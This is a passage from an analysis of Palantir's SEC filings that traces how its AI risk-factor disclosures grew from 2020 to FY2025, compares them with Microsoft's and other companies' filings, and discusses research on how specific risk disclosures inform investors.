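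Palantir's risk factors are also in tension with its sales pitch that models are easy to replace. The heading of the licence passage warns that outside technology "may be difficult to replace". Both statements can be true, since the heading covers much more than LLMs and lawyers write such warnings cautiously. But investors have no figures to test the sales pitch with, such as the share of AIP's work that depends on its largest supplier or the time customers have needed to switch.

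Palantir is probably right, on the evidence of 2026, that losing one supplier needn't threaten the company, since it had other models to offer and kept growing. The episode is weaker evidence of how it would cope if several leading suppliers raised their prices together or kept their best models for their own products, because switching between them would then help much less.

Switching between models also doesn't protect Palantir from competition. Barchart's *Palantir Faces a Bigger Threat Than Valuation* argues that the labs that supply AIP could also displace it. It compares Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate of more than $44 billion with Palantir's 2026 revenue forecast, which is about a sixth as large. The comparison shows that Anthropic is larger but doesn't show that it is taking Palantir's customers, and Palantir's growth suggests that Anthropic hadn't taken many by the summer.

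LLMs that write code may pose a less direct but more important threat, because they make it cheaper for potential customers to try to build their own software. In the FY2025 report, Palantir describes such in-house software as its main competition. Palantir's freedom to choose among suppliers would not protect it, since a customer could use almost any leading model for such a project.

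## How do these disclosures compare with Palantir's earlier filings and with other companies'?

Palantir was warning investors about AI nearly three years before it launched AIP, and has since expanded its AI risk factor to about four times its original length. But the warnings now most relevant to its dependence on outside models, about licences and rival suppliers, date from 2020, when Palantir wrote them with ordinary software in mind.

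### The AI risk factor from 2020 to FY2023

On 25 August 2020, Palantir filed its *Registration Statement on Form S-1*, the document that introduces a company to investors before its shares first trade. The AI risk factor on page 34 has eight sentences. Palantir warned that algorithms might be flawed, that data might be poor or biased, and that it could face legal claims if AI-assisted analyses were "deficient or inaccurate". It also warned that its reputation could suffer if people objected to AI's effects on human rights, privacy or employment.

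In its 10-Q for the quarter ending in March 2021, Palantir kept five of the eight sentences word for word. It now described AI as a "significant and potentially growing" part of the business, instead of just a "significant" one, and added the biases of engineers and users to the list of problems. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act that April, but Palantir didn't mention AI law in the passage.

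The large revision came by the FY2023 report, filed in February 2024. The table compares four versions of the risk factor.

| Filing | Approximate length | Technology in the heading | Faulty output | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing document, August 2020 | 160 words | Machine learning | "Deficient or inaccurate" analyses | Not mentioned |
| 10-Q for March 2021 | 170 words | Machine learning | Same wording | Not mentioned |
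| FY2023 report | 410 words | Adds LLMs | Adds "hallucinatory" output from third-party AI | Forthcoming and proposed laws, with the EU as the example |
| FY2025 report | 650 words | Adds generative and agentic AI | Adds "unreliable" analyses | Adds existing laws |

Palantir therefore added LLMs and hallucination to the passage between spring 2021 and February 2024. The most likely year is 2023, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Palantir began deploying AIP a few months later. The FY2023 version also added mentions of copyright, the cost of testing AI, and the risk that AI would worsen cyberattacks.

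It is harder to tell when Palantir first mentioned the EU AI Act's fines, because it discusses them in its privacy risk factor. The current maximum can't have appeared in a filing before December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on it. The Commission's original proposal set a lower maximum of €30 million or 6% of turnover.

Palantir says the top privacy fine applies only to the most serious breaches, but it doesn't include that limit when it describes the top AI Act fine. The privacy warning already had the limit in the 2020 filing, and Palantir's lawyers may have added the AI Act fine to the existing sentence.

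### What changed by FY2025?

Between the FY2023 and FY2025 reports, Palantir added agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to the heading but not to the rest of the passage. The main sentence about errors still refers to "recommendations, forecasts, or analyses", as it did in 2020, when people mostly used the software to inform their own decisions.

That wording fits the manufacturer whose manager approves a transfer of stock that an LLM made up. It fits less well if the manufacturer lets an agent order transfers without approval. The agent might move parts from several warehouses before anyone noticed the error, and Palantir would find it harder to argue that a person had made the decision. The general warning about legal liability probably covers both cases, but an investor wouldn't learn from it that agents increase these risks.

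About half of the roughly 240 words that Palantir added after FY2023 concern cyberattacks. They cover malicious code that enters a system through AI-generated software, and attackers who use AI to write more convincing phishing emails. Other additions cover Palantir's own use of AI and AI's strain on energy supplies.

Palantir also made two smaller edits. It replaced "human rights" with "fundamental rights", the EU AI Act's term, and added a closing sentence saying that its technologies and practices may not reduce the risks enough. In 2020 it had said only that its practices were "designed to mitigate many of these risks", which could reassure investors more than a warning should.

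The sentence about hallucination didn't change between FY2023 and FY2025. Palantir doesn't name a model supplier or warn of losing one in any of the four versions.

Only one complete sentence from 2020 appears unchanged in the FY2025 passage, and almost any company that sells AI could use it. The sentence begins "As with many developing technologies" and warns that AI presents risks that could affect its adoption.

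### Old warnings that now cover LLMs

Palantir's 2020 Form S-1 already contained most of the licence warning (page 52), which is the closest the company comes to discussing the loss of a model. It also contained most of the warning about technology companies that become competitors and stop supporting Palantir's platforms (page 39).

Neither passage mentioned AI, but Palantir wrote both broadly enough that they now cover Anthropic, OpenAI and other suppliers whose products it didn't use at the time. Its warning about open-source software was also broad enough to cover ordinary code in 2020 and downloadable LLMs now.

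Palantir's descriptions of its warranties, refunds and limits on liability are just as old. Palantir first described these terms to investors when its main AI product was machine learning, and a customer with a claim over a hallucinated answer would rely on them.

The advantage of reusing these warnings is that a broad licence clause covers a new supplier from the day Palantir signs the contract, whereas a list of named products would need constant revision. The disadvantage is that investors can't tell from the wording when the risk has grown. The same sentence covers the loss of a mapping tool, which would inconvenience some customers, and the loss of several leading LLMs, which could affect most uses of AIP.

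By FY2025, Palantir had made its cloud warnings more specific than in 2020, adding the risks that its providers could lose favour with customers and that it could face penalties for using less computing than it had promised to. Palantir could have included some of this detail in a warning about LLMs.

The 2020 filing also contains an early version of the political risk that Palantir faced in 2026. In a list on page 33, Palantir warned that governments might change their attitude "towards us as a company" or no longer consider its platforms acceptable. These warnings concerned Palantir's own standing with the government. The list didn't mention that Palantir could also be affected if the government turned against one of its suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

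### How much of the wording is Palantir's own?

Vice's *Palantir Says Faulty AI and Privacy Regulation Are a Risk* singled out the AI warning the week of the 2020 filing. It argued that biased algorithms were more dangerous at a company so close to national security agencies. That may be right, but Palantir didn't write the warning with only its own business in mind.

Microsoft had published a very similar risk factor two years before Palantir, in its 10-K for the year to June 2018. The two headings differ by only a few words. Both companies wrote "AI algorithms may be flawed" and "Some AI scenarios present ethical issues", and both ended by warning about AI that proves controversial because of its effects on human rights, privacy or employment.

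Palantir made some changes. It referred to the "purported or real" impact of controversial AI, which allows for criticism it considers unfounded, and said its practices reduced many of the risks. But the order of the warnings and much of the vocabulary match Microsoft's so closely that Palantir's lawyers probably worked from Microsoft's text or a template based on it.

The resemblance continued after LLMs arrived. In its 10-K for the year to June 2023, Microsoft warned of liability under proposed AI laws in "jurisdictions such as the European Union". Palantir used the same phrase in its FY2023 report, about seven months later.

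The companies differ most in how they describe their model suppliers. In its 10-K for the year to June 2024, Microsoft named OpenAI as a long-term partner whose models it used across its products, and also listed it as a competitor. Palantir warns that a supplier might become a competitor but doesn't say which one.

Their business models explain some of this difference. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its profit, so it had to explain the relationship in its accounts. Palantir buys access to models from many suppliers. If no single contract is large enough to be material, it has less reason to name a supplier. Its defence customers may also not want it to disclose which models they use.

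Palantir has more reason than Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake to warn about a federal ban on a model supplier, because it gets more than half of its revenue from governments. The other three also offer other firms' models in their products, but they sell mainly to businesses, so a ban would probably affect a smaller share of their sales.

Contracts can also change what a company needs to disclose. Snowflake announced a multi-year, $200 million agreement with Anthropic in December 2025. If such an agreement commits a company to a minimum payment, the supplier may become important enough to discuss by name, just as Palantir discloses its minimum spending on cloud services.

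### What do studies of AI risk factors show?

Palantir was early to disclose AI risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, combining keyword searches with closer reading. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in the 2024 filings. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often.

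*AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025), by the business research group The Conference Board, found a higher share among the large companies in that index, with 72% disclosing at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. The two studies cover different companies and years, so the gap between 43% and 72% doesn't measure growth in disclosure.

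Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about how companies were reducing the risk. Palantir does better on one point, because it describes tools for controlling access to data and testing models. Palantir also sells those tools, so the description promotes its products as well as informing investors.

Such counts can mislead, as Palantir's filings show. A study that recorded only whether a company mentioned AI risk would treat Palantir's 2020 and FY2025 passages alike, although the FY2025 passage is four times as long. A word count would show the growth but not that half of the latest additions concern cyberattacks. A search for "AI" would miss the licence passage.

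Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, used a measure closer to what investors need. They counted specific items in risk factors, such as names, places, dates and sums of money, relative to the length of the text. When risk factors were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to the reports, and analysts seemed better able to judge the companies' risks.

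By that standard, Palantir's AI passage is very general. In about 650 words, it names no organisation or place except the EU and gives no dates or amounts. The cloud passage that follows names Amazon and Microsoft several times. Naming a supplier lets investors check its prices, finances and disputes with the government, though a name alone doesn't make a warning useful.

Changes from one year to the next can also be informative. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared successive reports by US companies from 1995 to 2014. Companies that substantially changed their wording tended to have worse share returns afterwards, and changes to risk factors were especially informative about later returns. Investors apparently didn't notice the changes at first.

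That is an average across thousands of companies, and it fits Palantir poorly. Palantir more than doubled the length of its AI passage by FY2023 as it launched a successful product, and its revenue then grew quickly. The new text reflected the growth of Palantir's AI business at least as much as any increase in risk.

### Is standard wording a fault?

Companies have good reasons to reuse each other's warnings. Many face the same risks, and a company that describes a common risk in unusual terms could look more exposed to it than its competitors. Familiar wording also makes reports easier to compare, and lawyers know how courts have treated it. A detailed warning can go out of date within months or reveal contract terms to rivals.

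Even when a passage is full of standard wording, its length and place in the report may reflect the company's situation. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors also appeared to use this information when valuing shares.

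But the legal defence is limited, because courts have refused to protect companies whose warnings were only boilerplate. Palantir's cloud passage is a workable compromise. It names the two main providers and covers the rest with "other third parties". The company could describe its model suppliers the same way without disclosing its contracts or rewriting the passage whenever AIP adds a model.
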